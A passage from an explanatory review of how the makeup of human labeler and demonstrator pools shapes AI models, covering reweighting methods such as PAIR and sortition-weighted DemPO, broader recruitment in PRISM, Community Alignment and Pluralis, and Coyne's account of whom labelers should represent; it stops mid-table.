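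The models were more alike in which groups they matched best. Across 60 groups of Americans in the Pew surveys, the average correlation between two models' rankings of these groups was 0.67, where 1 means the same order. The rankings were very similar for income groups (0.91) and much less similar for ethnic groups (0.3). Different teams built several of these models, so their common tendencies may come from something other than one skewed pool of labelers, such as similar pretraining text.

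The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, almost the opposite of the well-educated liberals whom OpenAI's feedback-trained models had matched. The results may differ because the studies turned model outputs into opinions in different ways. Elle converted reward scores into percentages, so a model that scored all the options about equally would best match groups whose members are evenly divided. The OpenAI models were very confident in their answers, which would make them best match groups that mostly agree. Whatever the reason, the result makes it hard to claim that human feedback generally moves models toward the views of educated liberals.

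In newer work on moderation, too, which groups a model agrees with most depends on the comparison. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' judgments of harmful content with those of people from different groups. In most of its tests, the models agreed least with men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and most with women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When the researchers used only one dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model. How closely a model agrees with a group doesn't show whether members of that group labeled its training data.

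### When people teach by demonstration

Differences between demonstrators can also carry over to a trained system. Oliveira and colleagues' cooking agents took on the average generosity of the group whose play they had learned from, and the robots in Rana and colleagues' study tended to get better ratings when experienced people had taught them. But sharing onions in a game is very different from deciding when to enter a bedroom, and experience with a robot arm is a skill rather than a view about what is acceptable. Neither experiment compared older demonstrators with younger ones.

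How differences between demonstrators affect a robot depends on the training method. Suppose half the demonstrators steer a robot past a seated person one meter away, and half keep two meters away. A simple copying method that minimizes the squared error between the robot's movements and theirs would produce a distance of 1.5 meters, which none of them chose. If two-thirds of the demonstrators preferred one meter, the distance would shrink to about 1.3 meters. A method that can represent several ways of doing a task might instead copy each group some of the time, so the same person could find the robot considerate on one trip and intrusive on the next.

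Averaging demonstrations can remove a limit that every demonstrator respects. If half the demonstrators pass a seated person on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through that person. A more varied pool of demonstrators could make this failure more common unless the developer uses a method that keeps the two routes separate.

People may steer robots distinctively enough for an algorithm to recognize who made a recording. That would show that the recordings preserve personal style, but not that style varies with age or culture, or that a robot trained on everyone's recordings retains it.

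An experiment like Ali and colleagues' could test whether differences between groups of people carry over to the robots trained on their demonstrations. Older and younger people would steer the same robot around the same occupied rooms, without a script and after enough practice to handle the controls equally well. The researchers would train one robot on each group's recordings and measure how close each robot came to people, how long it waited at doors and which rooms it avoided. They would also train robots on random halves of the whole pool, to see how much two robots differ by chance. Older and younger people would then share a room with each robot, without knowing who had trained it, and say when it came too close.

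## Reweighting the people already in the data

The cheapest remedy for a skewed pool is to keep its labels and count some of them more than others. Pollsters routinely do this with survey answers, but Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) say in their AAPOR short course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, that machine-learning researchers typically don't. Weights can correct a pool's average if the developer has recorded the traits that matter and has enough people with each of them. They can't supply the views of people who are missing, and they reduce precision more when the pool is more skewed.

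### Copying labels

Post-stratification sorts labelers into groups and weights each labeler by their group's share of the target population divided by its share of the pool. Eckman and colleagues built their method, PAIR, on this rule. In their main example, each tweet has six labels from type A labelers and three from type B, and type A labelers are less likely to judge a tweet offensive. The two types are equally common in the population, so type A labelers get a weight of 0.5 / (2/3) = 0.75 and type B labelers get 0.5 / (1/3) = 1.5.

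Only the ratio between the weights matters, so PAIR can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. It then keeps each A label and duplicates each B label once, which makes 12 labels, half from each type.

Because PAIR copies whole labels, it has to round the weights. If a pool were 55% A and 45% B, the weights would be 0.91 and 1.11. Both round to 1, so PAIR would copy nothing. Multiplying both by 9.9 first would give 9 and 11, the right ratio, but would make the dataset about ten times as large. A developer could avoid both the rounding and the copying by multiplying each label's contribution to the training loss by its weight. In a keynote talk, Eckman (2025) listed how to use weights in training as a question that needs more research.

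To test PAIR, Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 English tweets that each had 15 real labels. They used 12 of these to estimate the share of people who would call each tweet offensive, then lowered that share by 5 to 30 percentage points for type A and raised it by the same amount for type B. With a 30-point shift, a tweet that half the original labelers found offensive would offend 20% of type A and 80% of type B.

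They drew simulated labels from these rates and built four datasets. One was representative, with six labels of each type per tweet. Two were skewed, one with six A labels to three B labels and the other with nine to three. The fourth was the six-to-three dataset after PAIR copied the B labels. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model that researchers often use to classify text, on 2,000 tweets from each dataset and tested it on 500 others.

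At the largest bias, the types differ by 60 points, so the two-group formula predicts that the six-to-three pool will understate offensiveness by 10 points and the nine-to-three pool by 15. As predicted, models trained on the skewed datasets gave probabilities further from the true shares as the bias grew. PAIR kept the probabilities about as close to the true shares as the representative dataset did. Predictions of the yes-or-no label got worse for all four datasets as the difference between the types grew.

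Only about 17% of the original labels marked a tweet as hateful. Eckman and colleagues suggest that this rarity and the design of their simulation hid any benefit of PAIR for hate speech. Simulated rates can't fall below zero. Suppose 10% of the original labelers called a tweet hateful and the bias is 30 points. Type A's rate falls only to 0%, while type B's rises to 40%, so a balanced pool averages 20% and the six-to-three pool averages about 13%. The test seems to compare predictions with the original 10%, which would make the skewed pool look better than the balanced one.

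This can't be the whole explanation, because at some levels of bias the adjusted models also beat the representative ones, although their labels had the same problem. Eckman and colleagues generated each dataset only once, so chance may have played a part. Between 40% and 60% of the original labelers had marked the ambiguous tweets, so no rate could fall to zero. That may be why PAIR showed signs of helping with hate speech on these tweets.

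### What unequal weights cost

A copied label adds no new opinion, so a weighted dataset is worth less than its size suggests. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. Healthcare Economist, a blog, gives the usual formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

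In PAIR's example, six labels have a weight of 1 and three have a weight of 2. The weights add up to 12 and their squares add up to 18, so the effective sample size is 12²/18, or 8. Nine labels therefore count as eight, which is a small loss for removing the skew.

Reweighting shrinks the effective sample size much more when the pool is more skewed. If 95 of 100 people belong to group A and five to group B, weighting the groups to equal shares gives each A member a weight of about 0.53 and each B member a weight of 10. The effective sample size is then about 19. CRAN's *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide for users of the statistical language R, expresses the same loss as a design effect, the factor by which weighting inflates the variance, which is about 5.3 in this example.

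Whether reweighting is worthwhile depends on how much the groups disagree and how many people are in the pool. Suppose 40% of group A and 60% of group B call an answer unsafe, so the true average is 50%. Without weights, the skew would put the pool's average off by 9 points. The table compares three options. The last caps B's weight at 3, so B counts for 23% of the total instead of 50%.

| People in the pool | Weights | Error from skew | Typical chance error | Combined |
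|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 9.0 points | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 100 | Full | 0 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| 100 | Capped at 3 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | None | 9.0 | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | Full | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | Capped at 3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

With 100 people, full weighting is slightly worse than no weighting, because half the estimate then depends on five people. Capping the weights works better than either. With 1,000 people, 50 of them in B, full weighting is clearly best. A developer with a small pool may therefore have good reason to leave some of the skew in place.

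These figures assume that each person judges the answer once. If the five members of B supplied 200 labels each, the dataset would contain 1,000 labels from B, but still only five people's views. Calculating the effective sample size from labels instead of people would hide this.

### Missing groups and unrecorded traits

Reweighting can't represent a group with no members in the pool, because there are no labels to weight. Only one of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey was over 54. A developer could let that person stand for everyone over 54. If this age group made up a third of the target population, that contractor would carry a third of the total weight, and the results would be about as precise as those from seven equally weighted people. The developer would also be assuming that an 80-year-old would judge as this contractor does.

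Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter describe multilevel regression and poststratification, which estimates each subgroup's opinion with a statistical model and then combines the estimates using population shares. The model can fill gaps with data from similar groups, but this also relies on an assumption about people nobody asked. For example, it could estimate the views of older women without a degree from those of other older people, other women and other people without degrees.

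Even a group in the pool may not have labeled a particular item. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter say that items usually get about three labels. If a third of all labels come from type B, about 30% of items with three labels will have none from B. Weights can still correct the average across many items, and the model may learn B's view of an item from similar ones. But weights can't make each item's labels representative, as PAIR's simulation could by fixing the number of B labels at three per tweet.

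Developers must also know which traits to weight by. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, explain that a pool is biased when people's likelihood of taking part correlates with the labels they give. In their example, a keen cyclist annoyed by cars parked in bike lanes may be more willing than others to label photos of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation.

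Suppose half the labelers are cyclists, compared with a tenth of the city. Cyclists see a violation in 80% of the photos, and everyone else sees one in 50%. The labelers' overall rate will then be 12 points higher than the city's. If cyclists are equally common among younger and older labelers, weighting by age won't change this. Weighting by cycling would fix it, but only if the developer had asked labelers whether they cycle.

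Survey research gives some idea of how much bias remains after weighting on the standard traits. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) compared more than 30,000 interviews from opt-in online panels with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and the best weighting method tested reduced this only to about 6.

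The choice of traits to weight on mattered more than the choice of statistical method. The simplest method tested was raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits match. More complex methods never beat it by more than 0.3 points. Adding political traits such as party and ideology to age, sex, race, education and region removed a further 1.4 points of error. On questions about political engagement, where the unweighted error was 22.3 points, weighting on demographics alone removed 2.9 points, and adding political traits raised the reduction to 11.7.

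These results may understate what demographic weights can do for a typical pool of labelers. The panel companies had already filled demographic quotas, so the weights had less skew to correct. Still, crowdwork platforms recruit much as online panels do. As the pollsters' samples grew from 2,000 to 8,000 people, the average margin of error shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias stayed at 6.3 with raking on both sets of traits.

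For safety labels, the equivalent of party and ideology might be a person's attitudes toward racism or how often they see toxic content, both of which have predicted labels in earlier studies. A developer could ask labelers about these but would also need to know how common each is in the target population, which a census does not record. The useful traits may also change with the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that the demographic groups that helped a model predict disagreement varied between datasets, and suggests that in some datasets individual preferences matter more than groups. In those datasets, demographic weights would make estimates less precise while correcting little.

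Reweighting also depends on people reporting their demographics accurately, and Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that some crowdworkers misstate theirs to protect their privacy. Suppose a pool has 950 younger people and 50 older ones, and 2% of the younger people claim to be older. Those 19 people would make up more than a quarter of everyone recorded as older, and a large weight on that group would amplify their answers along with those of the people who really are older.

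### Choosing a panel by lottery

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) tested weights on real people's preferences. Its method, Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), borrows from citizens' assemblies, which choose members by a lottery with quotas so that they resemble the public. DemPO can train a model on the preferences of one panel chosen this way or use the lottery to weight everyone in the pool.

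Sana and colleagues set quotas for selecting a panel from the 1,394 people who had scored chatbot replies for PRISM. The quotas matched the panel to American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a category with 20% of the population needed between 18% and 22% of the panel. "Other" and "prefer not to say" had no quota. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members.

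Many different panels of 145 would satisfy the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm assigns each possible panel a probability to make the smallest individual chance of selection as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. People with the same seven traits have the same chance. Let *π*ᵢ be person *i*'s chance of being on the panel. These chances add up to 145 across the pool, so the average chance is about 10%.

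Let *L*ᵢ(*θ*) be the average DPO loss of a model with parameters *θ* on person *i*'s comparisons, and let *k* be the panel size. The hard version of DemPO draws a single panel *S* and ignores everyone else:

*L*_hard(*θ* | *S*) = (1/*k*) × sum of *L*ᵢ(*θ*) over the people in *S*

The soft version keeps everyone and weights them by their chance of selection:

*L*_soft(*θ*) = (1/*k*) × sum of *π*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*θ*) over the whole pool

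Averaging each person's comparisons first prevents prolific labelers from dominating, as a few Mechanical Turk workers could at Anthropic.

If someone repeated the lottery many times, person *i* would be on the panel in a fraction *π*ᵢ of the draws and would contribute *L*ᵢ(*θ*)/*k* each time. The average of the hard objective over all the draws is therefore exactly the soft objective:

average of *L*_hard(*θ* | *S*) over the lottery = *L*_soft(*θ*)

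With only one trait and exact quotas, soft weighting is the same as post-stratification. Suppose a pool has three members of group A and one of group B, and a panel needs one of each. B's only member is always chosen, and each A member has a one-in-three chance, so B's member gets three times the weight of each A member. Post-stratification gives the same ratio because it divides each group's population share, here one half, by its pool share, which is three quarters for A and one quarter for B.

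### How the panels performed

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the hard and soft versions, they trained one model on all the comparisons without weights and another on comparisons from 230 people marked in PRISM as a representative American sample. They also included the original model without preference training.

They tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the five models' answers to every question five times, which produced 15,000 rankings per model size. The table gives average scores, with four points for the best answer in a ranking and none for the worst.

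| Training data | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel (145 people) | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| American sample (230) | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel (1,394, weighted) | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone (1,394, unweighted) | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The closest thing to a test of reweighting is the soft panel against the unweighted pool, because both models learned from the same comparisons. At the largest size, the soft model's answer beat the unweighted model's 52% of the time. That is a real but small gain on these questions, and demographics may not account for all of it, because the soft version also counted each person equally before applying the weights, while the unweighted model counted each comparison equally. Training a model that counts people equally but uses no demographic weights would show how much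 each change contributed.

The hard panel's advantage was much larger. It beat the unweighted model 62% of the time at the largest size and came first at all three sizes. This is puzzling because the hard and soft objectives are equal on average, and statistical precision should if anything favor the soft version. Nobody's chance of selection can exceed 1, so the squared weights add up to at most 145. Kish's formula therefore gives the soft version an effective sample size of at least 145, the size of the hard panel.

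One explanation is luck, since the identity describes the average over all possible panels and Sana and colleagues trained on only one. Another panel that met the same quotas might have ranked below the soft version. The order was consistent across model sizes, but that does little to rule out luck if, as it appears, all three sizes used the same panel. The confidence intervals don't address it either, because the researchers calculated them by resampling the judge's rankings, not by drawing new panels.

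The identity also concerns the objective before training, so a model trained on the average of many panels' preferences may not behave like the average of many models each trained on one panel. A single panel might teach a more consistent style, which the judge could prefer, while conflicting preferences in the whole pool could partly cancel out.

Country could matter too, because the quotas covered seven traits but not where people lived. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. The soft version drew on the same international pool, so the two could differ in their mix of countries only because of who happened to be drawn. The American sample came second to the hard panel on principles written by Americans, which suggests that living in the United States did not give the hard panel its lead.

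Repetition in training looks like a more important difference. Sana and colleagues gave every model the same number of updates, enough to go through the full pool's 57,750 comparisons twice. The hard panel had only 5,737 comparisons, so its model trained on each one about 20 times. The American sample had 9,541, and its model trained on each about 12 times. These two models also ranked highest at every size.

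Both models had moved further from their starting point than the ones trained on the whole pool. To check whether this explained the ranking, Sana and colleagues retrained them for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed by about as much as the others'. The ranking stayed the same, and the hard panel's lead over the soft version shrank only from 0.45 to 0.43 points, so the size of the update is unlikely to explain the ranking on its own. But the retrained hard-panel model had still seen each comparison about 12 times, compared with twice for the soft one. Since all the models started without chat training, repetition may have made some of them better at answering questions in general.

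The soft version may also have had less effect in practice than its formula suggests. During training, the software divides each comparison's weight by the total weight in its small batch, so a large weight also raises the total it is divided by. If a batch held only one comparison, the weights would have no effect. Each update used about 33 comparisons, so the weights did matter, but people with large weights probably counted for somewhat less than intended. That would leave the soft model closer to the unweighted one.

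The most useful missing comparison is with a model trained on 145 people drawn at random, without quotas. If it did as well as the model trained on the hard panel, the advantage would come from training repeatedly on fewer people, not from matching the American public. Drawing several panels with quotas and several without would also show how much the results vary by chance.

### Weighting demonstrations

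Researchers have long weighted robot demonstrations, but mostly to favor good ones. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) describes several methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimate how skilled each person is in each situation while training a single policy, the rule the robot uses to choose its actions. Someone who grips well but steers badly can then count for more when picking things up and less when moving them. Their method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 tests, ranging from robot tasks to chess.

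Other methods weight demonstrations by what the robot can physically do. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) gives more weight to movements that the learner's body can follow. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* (2021) multiplies a feasibility score by a quality score.

None of these methods weights people by age, gender or country, and some could make a skewed pool worse. An algorithm that estimates skill might rate an older person's slower movements as clumsy, just as an automatic quality filter could. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) goes further and prompts new demonstrators to act in ways that fit what the robot has already learned. This raised success rates by up to 25 percentage points with just five demonstrations, which gives developers a good reason to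 use it. But if the robot first learned from young people, the prompts could steer older people away from their own habits.

Demographic weights would be hard to use. DROID's users lack the demographic information to calculate them, but they could still weight each collector equally, as DemPO does with labelers.

When researchers record demographics, they often have very few people. Suppose nine of ten demonstrators are young and one is old, while the target population is evenly split. The older person would get a weight of 5 and everyone else 0.56, which would reduce the effective sample size from ten to fewer than four. If the older person were left-handed or had a sore shoulder, half the training signal would reflect it. The weighting would also amplify everything else in that person's recordings, including the layout of their home.

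Very large weights can also make training numerically unstable. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics* avoids this by sampling heavily weighted recordings more often instead of multiplying their loss. However, the robot would still be trained repeatedly on recordings of one older person.

Reweighting can correct the average a robot uses to learn a soft constraint, but it does nothing for Scobee and Sastry's method. A single recorded trip through the bedroom stops that method from inferring a ban on going there, however little weight the trip has. If nobody made the trip, the data contain no example of it to weight.

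When the pool is this small, recruiting a few more people can help far more than adjusting the weights. If the developer with ten demonstrators added four older people, the pool would still need some weighting, but its effective sample size would rise from less than four to almost 13.

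## Recruiting a different pool and deciding whom it should represent

Reweighting existing labels can't add the views of people who never joined the pool, so a developer who wants those views has to recruit people who hold them. Researchers have recently built much broader pools than the few dozen contractors behind InstructGPT. Their work shows that recruitment can reach new people, but there is still little evidence about how much a broader pool changes a trained model. The developer also has to decide whom the pool should represent, which depends on the labelers' task.

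### What each kind of sample can answer

Recruiters can use quotas, which reserve a number of places for a group, to build several kinds of sample. They can build a census-matched sample, where each group gets places in proportion to its share of the population, or give every group the same number of places.

Suppose 90% of a town's residents speak the majority language at home, 10% speak another, and a developer can pay 200 labelers. The table shows each design's typical chance error, in percentage points, if about half of each group calls an answer unsafe.

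| Design | Majority speakers | Minority speakers | Error in the town's unsafe rate | Error in the gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census-matched | 180 | 20 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| Equal sizes | 100 | 100 | 4.5 (after weighting) | 7.1 |

The census-matched sample is better for estimating what share of the town would call the answer unsafe. But it has only 20 minority speakers, so a true gap of 20 points between the two groups is less than twice the typical chance error and could easily go unnoticed. Equal groups are better for finding out whether the two groups disagree, and DICES suits that purpose because its ethnic groups are roughly equal in size.

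Developers can also use quotas to recruit similar numbers of people from every region of the world. This helps them find objections that a mostly American pool would miss. But the unweighted average can't show what share of humanity objects, because it gives Oceania about as much weight as Asia.

None of these designs ensures that the people recruited from a group are typical of it. The opt-in panels that Mercer and colleagues studied met their demographic quotas but still produced inaccurate results.

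### PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) combined these designs. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour to talk with 21 language models and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". For the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific could match samples to simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate country studies and gave each world region a similar number of places; otherwise, Europeans and North Americans would have filled most of them.

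The participants were born in 75 countries, but the pool still leaned White, Western and educated. The researchers planned for at least 300 people in each of the two census-matched samples, which left roughly 900 for the 33 country studies, or about 27 per study. That is too few to describe opinion in Kenya or Chile, but it can add views the other samples lack.

Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when different people choose a model, without training one on the ratings. They drew a small group of participants at random, used the group's average ratings to choose one of the 21 models, and checked how well that model suited other people in the same country's sample. They repeated this for groups of 10 to 100 people drawn from everyone, and for groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people, or only of people aged 45 and over.

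Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. In the American sample, groups of men also made worse choices for the whole sample than mixed groups of the same size. But groups of 100 White participants appeared to choose slightly better for the whole sample than mixed groups of 100, while leaving non-White participants worse off. Perhaps people with more similar tastes settle on the majority's favorite more reliably. A developer who checked only average satisfaction would conclude that the all-White pool was better and miss its effect on non-White participants.

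Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being rated highest if an American participant saw its answer alongside those of three other models. A more representative pool can help a developer avoid a model that suits only one group, but there may still be no single model that most people put first.

Regional differences are harder to judge. One model fell seven places in the rankings among participants in Asia, and another rose seven among those in Africa. Random groups of 100 participants produced quite different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance. Participants also chose their own topics and rated overall quality, so their scores are only indirect evidence about what they would call unsafe.

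### The answers people get to judge

Meta's Community Alignment project drew on two separate pools of people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each country's sample to its population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race.

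The training dataset came from 3,603 other workers, whom the researchers hired through a labeling platform for $28 to $90 an hour. These workers made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. A subset of 2,215 workers is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but the researchers avoid calling it representative because they did not match it on education or region, though they had matched the survey sample on both.

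The survey is the better guide to public opinion. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers. For most prompts, two answers expressed opposite values, a third was balanced and the fourth was a chatbot's default. People in every country varied widely in which values they preferred. The answers of 21 language models covered a narrower range of values, which in English matched only 41% of people's preferences.

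Recruiting different labelers has a limited effect because they can choose only among the answers they see. Suppose a developer recruits many religious labelers to compare a chatbot's answers to a bereaved user who wants comfort. If all four answers are secular, the labelers' choices can't show that they would have preferred a mention of faith. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model for four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

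They then tested whether this affected training. They took prompts from PRISM and had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fit a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on choices among ordinary answers expressed those values better than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. This was true even when the answers came from 21 different models. Models trained on the more varied answers beat the original roughly 70 to 90% of the time.

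This is a large effect on a trained model, but it doesn't come from recruiting different people, since GPT-4o supplied all the preferences. GPT-4o also judged the results. The experiment shows how a developer could pay for a diverse pool and then waste it. To measure the effect of recruitment, researchers would need to ask a narrow pool and a balanced pool to label the same varied answers, then train a separate model on each pool's labels. Ali and colleagues came closer by training separate models on different groups' ratings, and they found small differences.

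### Judging safety where one lives

For *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected safety labels from people who knew the place where the chatbot's answer would apply. Their benchmark covers Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Regional teams wrote questions such as "Should I gift this?" and paired them with images. Each question and image is harmless alone, but together they may raise a local problem. For example, packing an e-cigarette for a trip is unremarkable in most countries, but Singapore prohibits bringing one in.

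Three raters judged each answer in the human-reviewed sample. They first decided whether it was safe under local laws and conditions, and then whether it was culturally appropriate. Recommending a clock as a gift puts nobody in danger, but in Chinese the phrase for giving a clock sounds almost the same as one for attending a funeral. With only one label, some raters might call this answer unsafe and others safe, even if they all agreed that it was rude but harmless. Asking two questions removes that source of disagreement.

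Parrish and colleagues used these labels to improve the instructions for an automated judge made up of several language models, not to train a chatbot. The changes raised the judge's accuracy by 4.7% on safety and 18.9% on appropriateness, relative to its starting accuracy. Even so, the judge reflected only part of the raters' local knowledge. For chatbots that rarely gave unsafe or inappropriate answers, it missed about two thirds of the violations that people had found.

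The pools were also very small. Twelve people rated the Indian material, four for each of three languages, and everyone in the Hindi and Tamil groups was Hindu. Nine of the paper's contributors rated the Korean-language answers. Eight were graduate students, and their median age was 27. In Singapore, the 15 raters came from Malay and Tamil language groups. There was no Chinese group, though roughly three quarters of the country's residents are Chinese. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that such labels can reflect the biases of these subgroups instead of a regional consensus.

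### What recruitment still misses

PRISM and the YouGov survey both recruited through online panels, so they reached few people who rarely or never use the internet. Matching on age doesn't solve this, because a 75-year-old who fills in surveys on a laptop may judge a chatbot quite differently from a neighbor of the same age who has never owned a laptop. Chatbots can also affect people who are offline, even if they don't use them, for instance if a clinic uses one to draft letters to patients.

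To reach them, a developer would have to pay interviewers to visit homes or community centers, where they could read the chatbot's answers aloud and record what people said. This would cost much more per label, so it makes most sense for a short list of contested cases where the developer suspects the online pool is wrong.

Country is a rough proxy for culture. Zhang and colleagues found that, on everyday prompts, preferences along the study's two main dimensions of values varied little between countries but a great deal within each. Recruiting more varied people in the five countries studied might therefore have added more new views than recruiting in a sixth. Country matters more for laws, such as Singapore's rule on e-cigarettes, and for customs that depend on a language.

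Agreement among local raters can also give a false impression of consensus. Parrish and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Values were above 0.9 in Singapore and Bangladesh but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. The high value in Singapore can't show that Singaporeans agree, because the largest ethnic group had no team of raters. The raters may have agreed because they had similar backgrounds, because the cases were clear or because they followed the same instructions.

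Instructions can hide the differences that a developer recruited raters to capture. The Pluralis raters had to consult written standards on borderline cases, where local views are most likely to diverge. Raters in Dhaka and Seoul could give the same label because they had read the same standard, even if their own views differed. Telling raters to judge within their own cultural context reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

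Kirk and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. This leaves room for real differences but makes scores harder to compare. If one person gives an answer 40 points and another gives it 80, they may disagree about the answer or just use the slider differently. A developer could take a middle course by defining what labelers judge but letting them set the standard. For example, it could tell them to judge only the chatbot's reply, not the user's words, and let them decide whether the reply would be acceptable where they live.

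### Recruiting people to write the rules

A developer could also recruit the public to choose the written rules that a language model applies. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in Collective Constitutional AI, which produced the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used to test their models.

With this method, the company's own staff usually choose the principles. Whether staff or the public choose them, a language model then decides what each principle means for a particular answer. A clause against disrespecting people's customs could settle thousands of cases, but the public would have voted only on its general wording. The model would have to work out from its training text whether recommending a clock breaks the rule.

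People may also want one thing in general and choose another in practice. Kirk and colleagues asked participants how important various qualities were in a chatbot, and later asked which of these had mattered when they chose an answer. The two sets of responses were only weakly related, though differences between the conversations and models could explain some of this. Participants mostly agreed on the importance of being factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Scores for the importance of reflecting their values averaged 54 and varied widely.

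A public panel could therefore agree quickly on accuracy and still leave the hard questions unresolved. It might vote for a rule about customs and then dislike the answers the rule produces. Before the final vote, a developer could show the panel how a model applies each proposed rule to a dozen real cases, so members could change wording that led to results they didn't want.

Who makes the final decision matters as much as who takes part. OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment survey asked members of the public how the company's models should behave, but OpenAI decided which changes to adopt, so the participants were advisers. If their votes had bound the company, the same people answering the same questions would have been making the decisions.

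### Users, people affected, citizens or competent judges

In the household robot example, a family wants the robot to bring water to a grandparent who cannot get out of bed. The person who bought the robot is its main user. The grandparent and a visiting care worker never chose it but have to live with it. Other citizens have an interest in whether robots may record in private homes. A nurse knows what could cause choking.

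Each of these people has a good claim to answer a different question. The buyer can decide which chores come first, and the grandparent can decide whether the robot must knock. The public can use laws to limit what the robot records. The nurse should advise on the water. A pool that matched the national population would be poorly suited to most of these questions, and a pool of the company's customers might leave out the grandparent.

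Recruiting in many countries doesn't settle this choice either. Ego4D recorded people in nine countries, but a household robot trained on such videos would still learn from the people who did the chores, and little from those who were asleep in the next room or needed help getting out of bed.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, by Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto, offers a way to match people to questions. Labelers may extend the designers' judgment, supply evidence or hold authority. Coyne argues that the choice depends largely on what would make an answer to the question correct:

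- If the answer doesn't depend on what anyone believes, as with the safe dose of a drug, labelers should supply evidence, and developers should choose people who know the subject.
- If the answer depends on a community's standards, as with whether a phrase is offensive, labelers again supply evidence, but now about the community. A representative sample is usually the best source.
- If reasonable people keep disagreeing and no standard settles the matter, either the designers or a body with authority can decide. Coyne would leave a chatbot's tone to its designers, but would seek binding public input on whether it should take sides in a political controversy.

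In Coyne's view, a balanced pool of labelers has authority only if it is a random or representative selection of the public and the company accepts that the labelers' decisions bind it to some degree. PRISM did not fully meet either condition, because even its census-matched samples consisted of people who had signed up for online work, and no company had promised to follow their ratings.

### One gift in three roles

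Suppose someone in Singapore photographs a clock and asks a chatbot whether to give it to a colleague's mother. The chatbot calls it a thoughtful present. A developer asks a pool of Malay and Tamil speakers, with no Chinese members, whether this answer is acceptable. How serious the absence of Chinese members is depends on the labelers' role.

If the labelers stand in for the designers, they only have to apply the company's policy. If that policy covers only physical danger and illegal acts, the answer is acceptable, and a Chinese labeler who rejected it would be misapplying the policy. The missing group matters only if its absence makes the other labelers worse at applying the policy, and better training could fix that without changing who is in the pool.

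A policy can also tell labelers to reject anything that would offend local people. Coyne points out that the designers may themselves prefer to follow the community's judgment. Labelers then have to know what the community thinks, so the company should select them as it would if it were using their labels as evidence of the community's views.

If the labelers supply evidence, it matters whether the question is about fact or opinion. One fluent Mandarin speaker could explain why the gift sounds like a reference to a funeral, and a hundred more would add little. But finding out how many Singaporeans would want a warning requires a sample. Suppose 60% of Chinese residents and 10% of everyone else would want one. If three quarters of the population is Chinese, the true figure is 47.5%, but a pool with no Chinese residents would give 10%. Weighting can't remove this 37.5-point error.

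If the labelers hold authority, they decide what the chatbot should do. They might require a warning for everyone, allow one only when the user mentions a Chinese recipient, or leave gift advice unchanged. Excluding Chinese residents would then be unfair even if it didn't change the result. If 30% of every group wanted a warning, the exclusion would cause no sampling error, but most of the population would still have had no part in the decision, and learning their average opinion from another survey wouldn't give them a vote.

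| Labelers' role | What they are asked | What the missing group causes | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
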